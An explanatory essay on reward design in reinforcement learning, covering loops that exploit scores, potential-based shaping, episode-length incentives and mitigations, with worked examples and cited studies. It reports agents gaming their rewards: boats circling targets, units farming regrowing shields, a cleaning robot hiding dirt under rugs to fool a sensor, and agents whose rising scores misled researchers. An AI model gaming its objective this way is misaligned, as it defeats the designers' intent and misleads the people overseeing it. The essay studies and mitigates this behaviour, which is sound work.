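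On a circle far from the goal, the bicycle heads towards the goal for half of each lap and away from it for the other half. The original score rewarded the first half and did not penalise the second, which put the bicycle back in position to approach again. If the score were 1 point per metre of approach, a lap with a radius of 20 metres would earn 40 points and bring the bicycle no closer to the goal.

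A penalty for driving away would help only if it were large enough. At 0.9 points per metre of retreat, the bicycle would lose 36 points and earn 40 on the same lap, so it would still gain 4 by circling. In the undiscounted case, it is sufficient for the extra points around every cycle to add up to zero, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known faults in shaping to extra points that don't come from a potential. A potential is a number attached to each state, and changes in that number serve as the score.

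DeepMind researchers later designed a test that deliberately lets an agent undo its progress without an extra penalty and repeat the rewarded event. In the boat race from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an agent steers a boat around a small grid and earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. By default, it also loses 1 point every step. The agent is meant to complete laps as fast as possible, and a separate measure, hidden from the agent, records clockwise minus counter-clockwise motion over a run of 100 steps.

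The boat can also step off an arrow and back on. Each entry then takes two steps and earns a net 3 − 2 = 1 point, or 50 points over the run. Leike and colleagues designed the track so that this earns as much as racing. They trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps with 20 random seeds each, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because training was unstable. Both algorithms learned to score highly by going back and forth, and neither completed the race.

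The two behaviours earn the same score, so the score alone doesn't explain why the agents preferred the useless one. A likely reason is that an agent exploring at random finds a two-step pattern sooner than a full lap. The experiment shows that common learning algorithms will settle into a loop even when the intended behaviour would earn just as much. It doesn't show how often designers leave gaps that allow such loops, because the researchers made this one deliberately.

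In the boat race, a rule that made every loop that gains points score zero would also remove the reward for racing. If the state records only the boat's position, a lap is such a loop too, because it returns the boat to its starting tile with more points than before. To reward only laps, the designer has to include the boat's net progress in the state.

### Targets and shields that come back

In two other cases, the designers overlooked the reset because the game carried it out. CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the route. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games because they assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

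OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets, timing each circuit to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it still scored 20 percent more on average than human players. OpenAI says finishing the course in the normal way could not have produced such a score. The post describes a single agent and gives no scores or number of training runs, so it shows that the loop beat the intended behaviour on the score the designers had chosen, but is little evidence of how reliably other agents would find the lagoon.

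The same thing happened with a score that researchers wrote themselves. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, most of them new and told by the scientists involved. One comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. In this benchmark, a separate agent controls each unit of an army in battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded the agents for damage to enemy units, measured as lost hit points or shield points.

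In the game, Protoss units regrow their shields over time. Samvelyan recalls that when the agents could have killed these enemies, they instead repeatedly let the shields recover and damaged them again. Suppose a unit has 60 hit points and 40 shield points, and each point of damage earns one point. Destroying the unit at once earns 100 points and nothing after that, but letting the shield regrow first allows the agents to earn up to 40 more each time.

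While the agents wait, the enemy can attack them. But a score that counts only the damage an army inflicts leaves out the damage it takes, except where its losses reduce what it can inflict later. The designers overlooked the regrowth, and the score understated the harm of waiting for it. The account gives no figures for how often the agents did this or how much they gained.

### Monsters that are always worth killing

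In the game NetHack, the player explores a dungeon full of monsters and wins by retrieving an amulet from the bottom and returning to the surface. Dharna and colleagues note that winning is easy to detect but so rare that rewarding it alone gives an agent nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

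In the 2021 NeurIPS NetHack Challenge, many high-scoring agents learned to stay in the early levels and kill monsters repeatedly. This example fits the pattern of undoing and redoing less closely than the others, because the agents don't restore anything they have undone and only need more monsters to kill.

The mistake was in how the score awarded points, since a designer could hardly have overlooked that NetHack has many monsters. The score included points for going deeper, but evidently too few to draw the agents away from the steady supply of points near the surface. Risk may also have kept them there, since a character that dies on a deeper level scores nothing more. Camping is therefore similar to another fault, in which an agent waits near a goal because reaching it would end the run.

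### The rat bounty in Hanoi

People can exploit payments for events in much the same way. In 1902, during a global plague pandemic, the French colonial government in Hanoi tried to rid the city of rats. According to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*, hunters killed 20,112 rats on 21 June 1902 alone.

The government offered residents one cent per rat and accepted a tail as proof, so officials did not have to dispose of the bodies. Officials then noticed live rats without tails. Rat catchers had cut off the tails and released the animals into the sewers, where they could breed.

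The government wanted a city with few rats, but it paid for an event, the delivery of a tail. A tail earned the same cent whether the rat was dead or alive, so catchers lost no money by letting the rat go. Released rats could then breed, which reset the process by supplying new rats to catch. The officials overlooked this because they took a tail as evidence that a rat was dead, when it was only evidence that someone had caught one.

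The rat bounty differs from the cleaning robot in how soon the gain arrives and who collects it. A rat has only one tail, so releasing it could lead to more bounties only after it bred. Catchers as a group could expect to collect more bounties this way, but the benefit to any one catcher was uncertain because someone else might catch the young. The cleaning robot collects the whole gain from its own dumping one step later.

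The catchers also knew what the government wanted. In Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, Vann calls the episode "a story of the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful". According to a review in World History Connected, his book presents the exploitation of the bounty as agency and resistance. A historian therefore has to explain the episode partly through colonial rule and what people thought of it, while the arithmetic of the loop is enough to explain the robot's behavior.

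The surviving records are disorganised and incomplete, so they don't show how many of the rats that officials paid for were still alive. They support the claim that people exploited the bounty, but they aren't good enough to estimate how far this undid the campaign.

### Whether careful designers would have noticed

In most of these cases, a designer could not have found the fault by reading the score alone, though all the faults look obvious once someone has described them. The faults therefore don't show that the designers were careless.

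The event score of +1 per collection works well if the cleaning robot's dust bin is sealed and no new dirt arrives. The robot earns one point for each of the five patches it cleans, so it can't earn more than 5. If an engineer fits a bin that the robot can open, the best return over 100 steps rises from 5 to 50 under the same score, and the best policy includes dumping dirt to collect it again.

The timing of an environment can matter just as much. In a hypothetical racing game, a lap takes 60 steps and passes 12 targets, so racing earns 0.2 targets per step. In a side channel, a boat can circle past three targets that reappear every 12 steps, which earns 0.25 targets per step, or 25 percent more than racing. If the targets took 20 steps to reappear, circling would earn only 0.15 per step and the boat would race. A designer who knew only that each target was worth one point couldn't tell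 whether the boat would race or circle.

Dharna and colleagues draw the same lesson from CoastRunners. They think the agent probably wouldn't have circled if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon. They don't report an experiment that tests this, but the StarCraft case supports the general point. Rewarding damage is much safer when enemies can't recover, and the designers ran into the cycle of damage and regrowth only with the Protoss.

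Designers can look for such loops in advance. They can list every event that earns points, work out what would make each one possible again, and check whether repeating it would gain more points than it loses. In a world as small as the five-patch floor, a computer can check every closed sequence of moves. A game like StarCraft II has far too many to check, so the designer has to guess which ones matter.

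A common precaution is to reward each event only once, but this depends on recognising when two events are the same. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, Whidden stored the screens the agent had already seen and rewarded only screens that were sufficiently different. The agent quickly left its starting room, but then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing screens that counted as new. When Whidden raised the threshold for a new screen, the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

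Further training makes this kind of fault more frequent instead of correcting it, because the loop raises the score. Leike and colleagues contrast it with faults that lower the score. A robot that keeps falling over, for example, loses points, so further training tends to make it steadier. In the boat race, the agent gets no signal that stepping back and forth is a less valid way to earn points than driving around the track.

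For the same reason, the designer can mistake the fault for progress. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the StarCraft benchmark, recalls experiments in which rewards rose and the researchers believed the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run outside the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well. The agents were exploiting a gap in the software rather than repeating a loop, but the rising scores misled the researchers as a loop that earned reward would.

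As the objection says, researchers noticed these faults by watching the agents, and some of the repairs were simple. Samvelyan's team patched the shield exploit, and Whidden changed one threshold. But these failures happened in simulators and games, where a bad run does little harm and anyone can replay it. Designers would have less chance to notice a fault in an agent that acts more slowly or that nobody is watching.

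The recorded cases also can't show how common such faults are, because Dharna and colleagues set out to collect surprising behaviour. Their accounts include some striking successes but leave out scores that worked without surprises and loops that a designer spotted before running the system. They report that most experienced developers expect reward functions to have exploitable loopholes, and they advise against trusting a new objective even after extensive testing. That judgement comes from practice, and checking it against a failure rate would require also counting the designs that never went wrong.

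## Scoring net change so that loops earn nothing

A designer can keep loops from earning points by making the robot lose exactly as many points for undoing its work as it earned for doing it. If the cleaning robot loses 1 point for each dump, its score at each step is the change in the number of clean patches. The robot that loops after cleaning the floor then earns 5 points instead of 50, the same as the robot that stops.

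Scoring the change also covers resets the designer never thought of. If the robot loses a point for every patch that becomes dirty, whatever the cause, it can no longer gain by opening a second window to let in more dust. It scores 5 with one window open or two, provided it ends with a clean floor.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell put this idea into a general form in 1999. The designer keeps the task's own score and gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which says roughly how promising the state is. For every move from s to s′, the agent then receives an extra

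F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where F now stands for the extra points and no longer for visit counts. A football-playing robot shows the difference this makes. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, describes how a robot with a bonus for getting the ball may "vibrate" against it, touching it continually without trying to score. If the potential is instead 1 when the robot has the ball and 0 when it doesn't, the robot loses a point each time it lets the ball go.

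To see what the extra points add up to, write out the discounted total for three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, and over T steps it leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The states in between cancel out, so the path doesn't matter. A loop of L steps that starts and ends in state s adds (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero without discounting. Height behaves the same way, since a hiker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they descended. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) makes the comparison precise with a version of vector calculus in which the extra points are the gradient of the potential.

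In Klassen's row of places, a bicycle that gets 3 extra points for each forward move gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. Subtracting 3 points for each backward move turns that gain into a loss of 2 points, the same as it would lose with no extra points at all. Some training methods for language models score reasoning steps by net change in a similar way.

### Why the best policy stays the same

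The proof needs only the Bellman equation. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return available to an agent that takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Then

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the bracket add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

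The term r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the task's score plus the extra points, so Q(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation for the new score. With γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q(s, a) − Φ(s) is the best return under the new score. In any given state, the extra points lower the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

Klassen points out that the same subtraction applies to every policy, not just the best one, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) reaches the same result by counting visits to states. Each arrival in a state adds its potential, and each departure removes it. After accounting for discounting, arrivals and departures balance everywhere except at the start, so the extra points change every policy's return by the same constant.

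The new score ranks all policies as the old one did, so it meets the strict standard that Skalse and colleagues set for a proxy that cannot mislead. But it also keeps every fault in the task's own score. Suppose the designer keeps the event score of +1 per collection and adds the change in the number of clean patches. Without discounting, the robot that stops now earns 10 and the robot that loops earns 55, so looping still earns 45 points more. The repair at the start of this section worked because the designer replaced the event score with the net change. Shaping, as the theorem defines it, never replaces the original score.

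### The sense in which no other form is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the potential form is necessary unless the designer makes further assumptions about the world. Without them, any other change to the score, apart from multiplying all scores by a positive number, may lead to worse policies. According to Parr, every extra score that doesn't come from a potential changes the best policy in at least one world.

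The designer's actual world may be different. For example, the event score does no harm if the robot's dust bin is sealed and no new dirt appears. Grześ notes that a designer who knows every transition probability can find other harmless additions, such as extra points with the same average for every action in every state. The potential form is the one a designer can use without that knowledge.

Parr observes that practitioners sometimes leave the discount out of F and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s). When γ is below 1, the potential terms in this version don't cancel completely, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

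### How a discount or a step cost breaks the tie

The incomplete cancellation is useful to a designer who wants net change to be the whole objective, because without discounting, the return is only the number of clean patches at the end minus the number at the start. The robot that loops, the robot that stops, and a robot that idles for 90 steps and cleans in the last ten would then all get the same return, which gives a learning algorithm no basis for choosing among them.

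Discounting breaks the tie between looping and stopping. Each turn of the loop changes the return by γ − d, where d is the penalty per dump. With d = 1 and γ = 0.99, each turn lowers the return by 0.01. A small penalty for using electricity has a similar effect. In the last column of the table, the robot loses 0.01 points for every step on which it moves, dumps or collects.

| Policy | Net change, γ = 1 | Net change, γ = 0.99 | Net change, γ = 1, with step cost |
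|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, then stop | 5 | 4.76 | 4.90 |
| Clean, then dump and re-collect | 5 | 4.49 | 4.00 |
| Recycle one patch throughout | 1 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Wait 90 steps, then clean | 5 | 1.93 | 4.90 |

Under the original event score, a step penalty stopped the loop only when it reached 0.5 points, and at that level it also stopped the cleaning. Under net change, any penalty above zero makes looping score worse than stopping, while cleaning still scores better than stopping at any penalty below 0.5. The step penalty doesn't discourage waiting, however, because a robot that cleans late does the same amount of work as one that cleans at once. Only the discount gives the late robot a lower score.

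In an endless task, the discounted total of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals (1 − γ) times the discounted total of the state score, minus the number of clean patches at the start. Scoring discounted net change therefore ranks policies in the same order as giving a point per clean patch per step. If the designer restores the γ and uses γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as the whole objective, every policy in such a task gets the same return, −Φ(s₀), so the robot has no reason to choose one policy over another.

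### Where a run stops

In an endless task with discounting, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero. In a run that ends, the term remains and depends on where the agent finishes. Grześ gives an example in which an agent in a state with potential 0 chooses between two end states. The first earns 100 points and has a potential of 10, while the second earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With the extra points, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second is worth 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

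The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops. The extra points then always add up to −Φ(s₀), because the agent loses on the last step whatever potential it had built up. If the cleaning robot's count of clean patches is a shaping term added to another score, the designer has to set that count to zero at step 100, which takes away the robot's 5 points. But if the net change in clean patches is the whole objective, the designer has to leave those points in place, because nothing else in the score distinguishes a clean floor from a dirty one.

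Researchers handle time limits in different ways. Grześ's argument covers runs that a trainer cuts off after a fixed number of steps, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) follows it. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) keep the ordinary potential at a time limit of 324 steps. By then, discounting at γ = 0.99 has reduced the potential to about 4% of its size, so they accept a small error.

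When the other potentials are negative, as they are when the designer uses minus the distance to a goal, setting the final potential to zero means that any ending raises the potential, even a fatal one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a small grid with a strip of lava, where touching the lava ends the run with no reward. Halfway to the goal, under a potential based on straight-line distance, a step into the lava earns about 0.5 extra points, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Dying is still not the best policy, because the extra points come to the same total either way and only the goal earns the task's own reward. But the theorem's guarantee covers only the best policy, not how an agent behaves while it is learning, and this potential more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training.

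### Faster or slower learning

Designers add a potential to speed up learning, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of Q(s, a) for each state and action and correct it after every step. Wiewiora compared one such learner that receives the extra points with another that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates for state s.

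Given the same experience, the two learners correct their estimates by identical amounts at every step, because the learner without extra points compares its estimates for s and s′, and the potentials in those estimates add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its correction. Their estimates therefore continue to differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s. Any rule that chooses by comparing the estimates for different actions, as almost all common rules do, gives each action the same probability for both learners. Wiewiora proved this for the standard algorithm Q-learning and reports that it extends to related algorithms.

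A potential is then a first guess that the agent corrects through experience. A bad guess can't change what the agent learns in the end, but it can take a long time to correct. Wiewiora warns that when the first estimates are too low, an agent may take time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal.

If the potential Φ equals V, the highest expected return from each state, every optimal action earns a combined score of zero on average and every other action earns less. Parr shows that a planning program that starts with estimates of zero then finishes after a single pass. Müller and Kudenko found that even this potential can fail when the agent has to learn by trial and error. On a 25 by 25 grid, learners that started with estimates of zero found the way quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. A learner that starts too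 high has to try every action, possibly several times, before it can tell which is best. One that starts too low tends to repeat the first poor action it tries, because that action looks better than the untried ones. Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential to make up for the mismatch, though this can distort the extra points at the end of a run.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials in 160 training runs, with ten random seeds per condition and a preregistered analysis plan. Their agents saw only a small area around themselves. On the lava grid, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable path than with no extra points. A potential based on straight-line distance made no detectable difference, probably because the straight line often runs through the obstacle.

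They also tried a bonus that rewarded approaching the goal but did not penalize retreating. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task. They calculated that going back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever earns about 2 points after discounting, which is comparable to the reward for reaching the goal.

Some agents with the shortest-path potential also got stuck in loops on a grid with a wall in place of lava, when they could see only a 5-by-5 area of squares. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the negative potentials, because an agent that stands still at Φ = −1 earns −0.99 + 1 = 0.01 extra points per step. They shifted the potential so that standing still lost points instead, but some agents still looped. The cause is still unknown. The proof shows that the extra points can't make a loop worthwhile, but an agent can still get stuck in a loop that isn't worthwhile.

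The classical theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods that revise their guidance during training, and identifies how the speed of revision relates to the stability of learning as an open question.

### Withholding credit when a stack falls

Robotics researchers have also dealt with reversals without using a potential. In *Good Robot!* (2020), Hundt, Killeen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack four blocks or put them in a row. Their baseline score gave the robot a point for each successful grasp or placement. At best, the robot completed 13% of its trials, using more than 200 actions per trial. In another case, it kept picking up the same object and putting it back in the same spot, succeeding at 99% of its grasps but completing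 no trials.

Hundt and colleagues then measured progress, such as the height of the stack relative to the goal. When an action reduced progress, they gave it a score of zero and reset the scene. The share of completed trials, averaged over stacks and rows, rose from 13% to 94%, and the number of actions per trial fell to about 22. The share rose to 97% when they also multiplied each score by the progress so far.

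Giving zero points for a reversal deters loops less than subtracting points does. The cleaning robot already got zero for dumping dirt, and it still scored well from its loop. In block stacking, taking a block off the top and putting it back would earn 0 + 1 = 1 point per round if the robot could continue, compared with 2 under the baseline. The reset prevents this by removing the stack. Hundt and colleagues introduced the zero score and the reset together, so the jump to 94% doesn't show how much each contributed.

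### When the potential measures the wrong thing

Scoring net change makes the path irrelevant, but the total still depends on the potential of the final state. If the designer assigns a high potential to a bad state, the agent does best to go there and stay.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, preprint, October 2026) describes a small world in which this happens. A robot has 40 steps on a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. It can carry patches to the bin one at a time, or it can cover a patch with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, and the robot's score at each step is the change in this count. Osei also added potential-based extra points to help the robot find the dirt. The true score, which the robot never receives, is the number of patches it delivers to the bin.

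Covering a patch raises the count by one, just as picking it up does. Covering is easier because the robot can go straight to the next patch without a trip to the bin. A discount or a step cost discourages looping, but here it makes covering more attractive.

Before training, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The one that covered dirt ended with a sensor count of 24.0 and a true score of zero. The one that did not cover dirt averaged a sensor count of 23.9 and a true score of 3.6, so the two were hardly distinguishable by sensor count. Osei then trained a robot on the sensor score for 500 runs. In its final test, it covered two patches and delivered none, for a true score of 0 out of 4.

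The repair adds a cost of 1 for each patch the robot covers and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the run ends. Three things can happen to a patch that disappears from the sensor's view:

| What the robot does with the patch | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks it up and delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks it up and never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row the proxy equals the true score plus the cost, so over a whole run

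proxy total = true total + cost total

Osei deducted the cost with a weight of 2. Ignoring the discount and the extra points for guidance, the robot's return is then the proxy total minus twice the cost total. By the identity, this equals the true total minus the cost total, so covering a patch now loses a point. At a weight of 1, the return would equal the true total, and at any lower weight, hiding dirt would still increase the return.

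The identity holds because Osei knew every way of fooling the sensor and defined the cost to match. The designer can calculate the cost from a record of the robot's actions, without seeing under the rugs, but a third trick that the cost left out would break the identity. The identity also requires that the robot carry only one patch at a time. Under these conditions, Osei derives that if a designer stops a run before the cost total can exceed K, the true total is never more than K below the proxy total. The experiments used the weighted cost and didn't test such a cap.

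With the cost in place, the trained robot covered nothing and delivered two patches, for a true score of 2 out of 4. Osei describes its policy as free of both exploits, but the reported cost total is 1, so it finished the run with an undelivered patch. Its totals satisfy the identity, since 3 = 2 + 1. The figures for the robot without the cost are harder to reconcile. Osei reports that its sensor count changed by 2 and ended at 23, but 20 squares look clean at the start, since four are dirty and the bin doesn't count, so a change of 2 should give 22.

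Both robots trained and were tested on a single layout, but they differed in more than the penalty. The repaired robot trained for 800 runs instead of 500. It also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every batch of training data. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true score fell back towards that of the unrepaired robot, even though the penalty still applied. Osei doesn't report results for a robot that had the demonstrations but not the penalty, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

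## How the length of a run becomes something to exploit

In the examples so far, every run of the cleaning robot lasted 100 steps, whatever the robot did. In many tasks, the agent's actions determine when the run ends. A game ends when the player wins or dies, and a delivery ends when the parcel arrives. The agent can then raise its total by making the run longer or shorter, and using a state score does not prevent this.

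### Waiting instead of finishing

Suppose an agent earns r points for each step it waits near a goal, and a single prize of B points for reaching the goal, which ends the run. Waiting forever is worth

r/(1 − γ)

With r = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, waiting forever earns a discounted total of 20 points, more than the prize of 10 for finishing. The agent therefore never finishes, even though the prize is 50 times the reward for one step of waiting.

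The same condition decides whether a delay of a single step pays. An agent that finishes now gets B, while one that waits a step and then finishes gets r + γB. Waiting is better whenever

r > (1 − γ)B

The right-hand side is the value the prize loses through one more step of discounting, which is 0.1 points here. If waiting earns the agent more points than that now, it will also do so at the next step, so the agent keeps putting off the finish. At γ = 0.95 the prize loses 0.5 points per step, and the agent finishes at once. At γ = 0.999 the prize would have to exceed 200 points for the agent to finish at once.

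A deadline limits how long the agent delays but doesn't remove its incentive to delay. If the run lasts at most 100 steps and the agent knows which step it is on, then with γ = 0.99 it gets its highest return, about 16.3, by waiting for 99 steps and finishing on the last one.

The cleaning robot's state score has the same weakness if the run ends as soon as all five patches are clean. Without discounting, a robot that cleans the whole floor by step 10 earns only 25 points, while one that cleans four patches and leaves the fifth until steps 99 and 100 earns 385. A finishing bonus of any size doesn't help, because the slow robot collects it too.

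The designer can remove the incentive by letting the run continue after the floor is clean, so that the finished robot keeps earning 5 points per step and reaches 475. A single reward of 450 points at step 10 would work just as well, provided it shrinks by 5 for every step of delay.

### When an early end pays

Negative scores have the opposite effect. Suppose the designer deducts a point for each dirty patch at the end of each time step, instead of adding one for each clean patch. With five patches, the score for each step is 5 lower than before, so over a fixed 100 steps every robot's total drops by 500 and the ranking stays the same. Now suppose there is an open staircase next to the robot, and falling down it on the first time step ends the run.

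| Policy | Steps | +1 per clean patch | −1 per dirty patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, then stop | 100 | 475 | −25 |
| Clean, then dump and re-collect | 100 | 430 | −70 |
| Drive down the stairs at once | 1 | 0 | −5 |

If the robot loses points at every step for each dirty patch, it scores best by driving down the stairs, because that ends the run. Adding a constant k to every per-step score adds k times the number of steps to an undiscounted return. This doesn't change how runs of equal length rank against each other, but when lengths differ, it rewards longer runs if k is positive and penalizes them if k is negative.

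Designers often subtract points for each step to make an agent finish quickly. This works only while finishing scores higher than giving up. If each step subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 10, an agent 12 steps from the goal would lose 2 points overall by going there, so it scores higher by ending the run immediately in any way that loses fewer than 2 points.

### Imitation scores that pay for survival

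*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found both incentives in adversarial imitation learning, a family of methods for copying an expert's demonstrations. A program called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action in a given state came from the expert and not from the agent. The higher D is, the more points the agent scores for that action.

The formula that converts D into points also determines their sign, which matters because the agent implicitly scores zero once a run has ended. The common choice, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent gains from every extra step, even a clumsy one. Under log D, which is never positive, the agent loses points on every step and gains by stopping early.

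Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect in a world with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal. The expert never goes back, so a fully trained discriminator gives that move roughly zero points. It gives about 0.301 for each move from 1 to 2 and 0.477 for the move to the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. The detour would earn less than the expert's route only if the move from 1 to 2 scored less than about 2% of what the final move scores, but it scores 63%.

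They then tested how much of the agent's success came from this reward for survival. They fixed the discriminator at D = 0.5 for every action, so that it held no information about the expert, and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls. The agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and outperformed a method that copies the demonstrations directly. A good result on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned from the expert.

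The same always-positive score did harm on tasks that call for speed. A simulated robot arm was trained on 600 demonstrations, recorded by people in virtual reality, to reach a block in as few frames as possible or push one block next to another. With this score, the agent failed completely. Another common formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's actions from the expert's, so most scores are negative. Agents then often ended their runs early instead of imitating the expert.

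The fix treats the end of a run as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, and has the discriminator score that state too. If that state's score is a, ending the run adds γa/(1 − γ) to the return instead of zero. The agent then gains from ending the run only where the expert's demonstrations also end. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate people. The cleaning robot's designer makes a similar fix by continuing to give reward for a clean floor.

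### What agents learn from a time limit

Trainers usually cut runs off after a fixed number of steps, which affects what agents learn. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state world. An agent can stay where it is for 0 points or jump for 1 point into a trap, where it loses 1 point per step from then on. The best policy is to stay until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't observe the remaining time can't learn this policy, so the best it can do is never jump.

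In a more realistic test, a Hopper agent had 300 steps to travel as far as it could. When it could observe the remaining time, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued. That is acceptable in a task like a sprint, where only reaching the line matters, but it is a fault in a task like delivery, where the robot has to stay upright afterwards.

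Without a clock or discounting, the standard agent's training became very unstable, and in one outcome the robot actively stayed in place. It collected at least Hopper's bonus for staying alive, much as the waiting agent collects its 0.2 points per step.

If the real task has no deadline, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating the cut-off as an interruption. The trainer adds an estimate of what the agent would have earned from its last state onward:

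return = points before the cut-off + γᵀ · V(last state)

where T is the number of steps before the cut-off. With this correction, an agent that trained on runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. The correction depends on a good estimate of V, so the agent needs enough varied experience to learn one.

A language model ends its own run by producing a token that marks the end of its response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the policy therefore determines response length, which in turn affects its training. Longer responses leave more room for reasoning and correction, but also for verbosity and accumulated errors. One method, ThinkPrune, gives zero points to any response above a token limit and lowers the limit during training. Another, LCPO, combines points for correct answers with a penalty based on length, so that the model keeps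 to a length budget given in the prompt.

Discounting also shortens runs when most of the points come at the end. Suppose success is worth 1 point, and one agent solves a task on turn 20 while another solves it on turn 40. Both have an undiscounted return of 1, but at γ = 0.99 their returns from the first turn are about 0.83 and 0.68. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this a length tax, because a turn that leaves the state unchanged delays every later reward by one turn. In its tests with language-model agents, discounting shortened runs at all three levels of task difficulty. Using an extra turn to check work also lowers the expected return, unless the check raises the chance of success enough to offset the delay.

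### When the means pays better than the goal

Even if reaching the goal doesn't end the run, the agent may prefer to wait just before it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, using a world with three states: the common state, the instrumental goal (here "the means"), and the terminal goal it helps the agent reach (here "the goal").

The agent can stay or move. A move from the common state reaches the means with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. A move from the means always reaches the goal, and the agent always returns from the goal to the common state. The true scores are 0 in the common state, −1 at the means and M at the goal. Marklund and colleagues compare policies by their average score per step over an endless run.

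Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. Under the intended policy, which always moves, the agent spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the goal. It earns −1 + 100 = 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the designer gives the means 5 points instead of −1 to encourage passing through it. Under this proxy, the intended policy earns 105 points every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step.

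| Policy | Share of steps: common / means / goal | Proxy per step | True per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 100% / 0% / 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 98% / 1% / 1% | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Go to the means and stay | 0% / 100% / 0% (long run) | 5 | −1 |

The agent goes to the means and stays there. It gives up a prize worth 20 times the proxy score for one step at the means, because taking the prize sends it back to the common state for 100 steps on average. Its true score is −1 per step, the lowest possible in this world. A much smaller error would have the same effect, since the agent stays at the means whenever the proxy score there is above about 0.99 per step.

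With discounting, the outcome again depends on how far ahead the agent looks. At a discount factor of γ = 0.95, an agent at the means gets about 117 points from moving on each time and 100 from staying, so it takes the prize. At γ = 0.99, it gets about 203 points from moving on and 500 from staying, so it stays.

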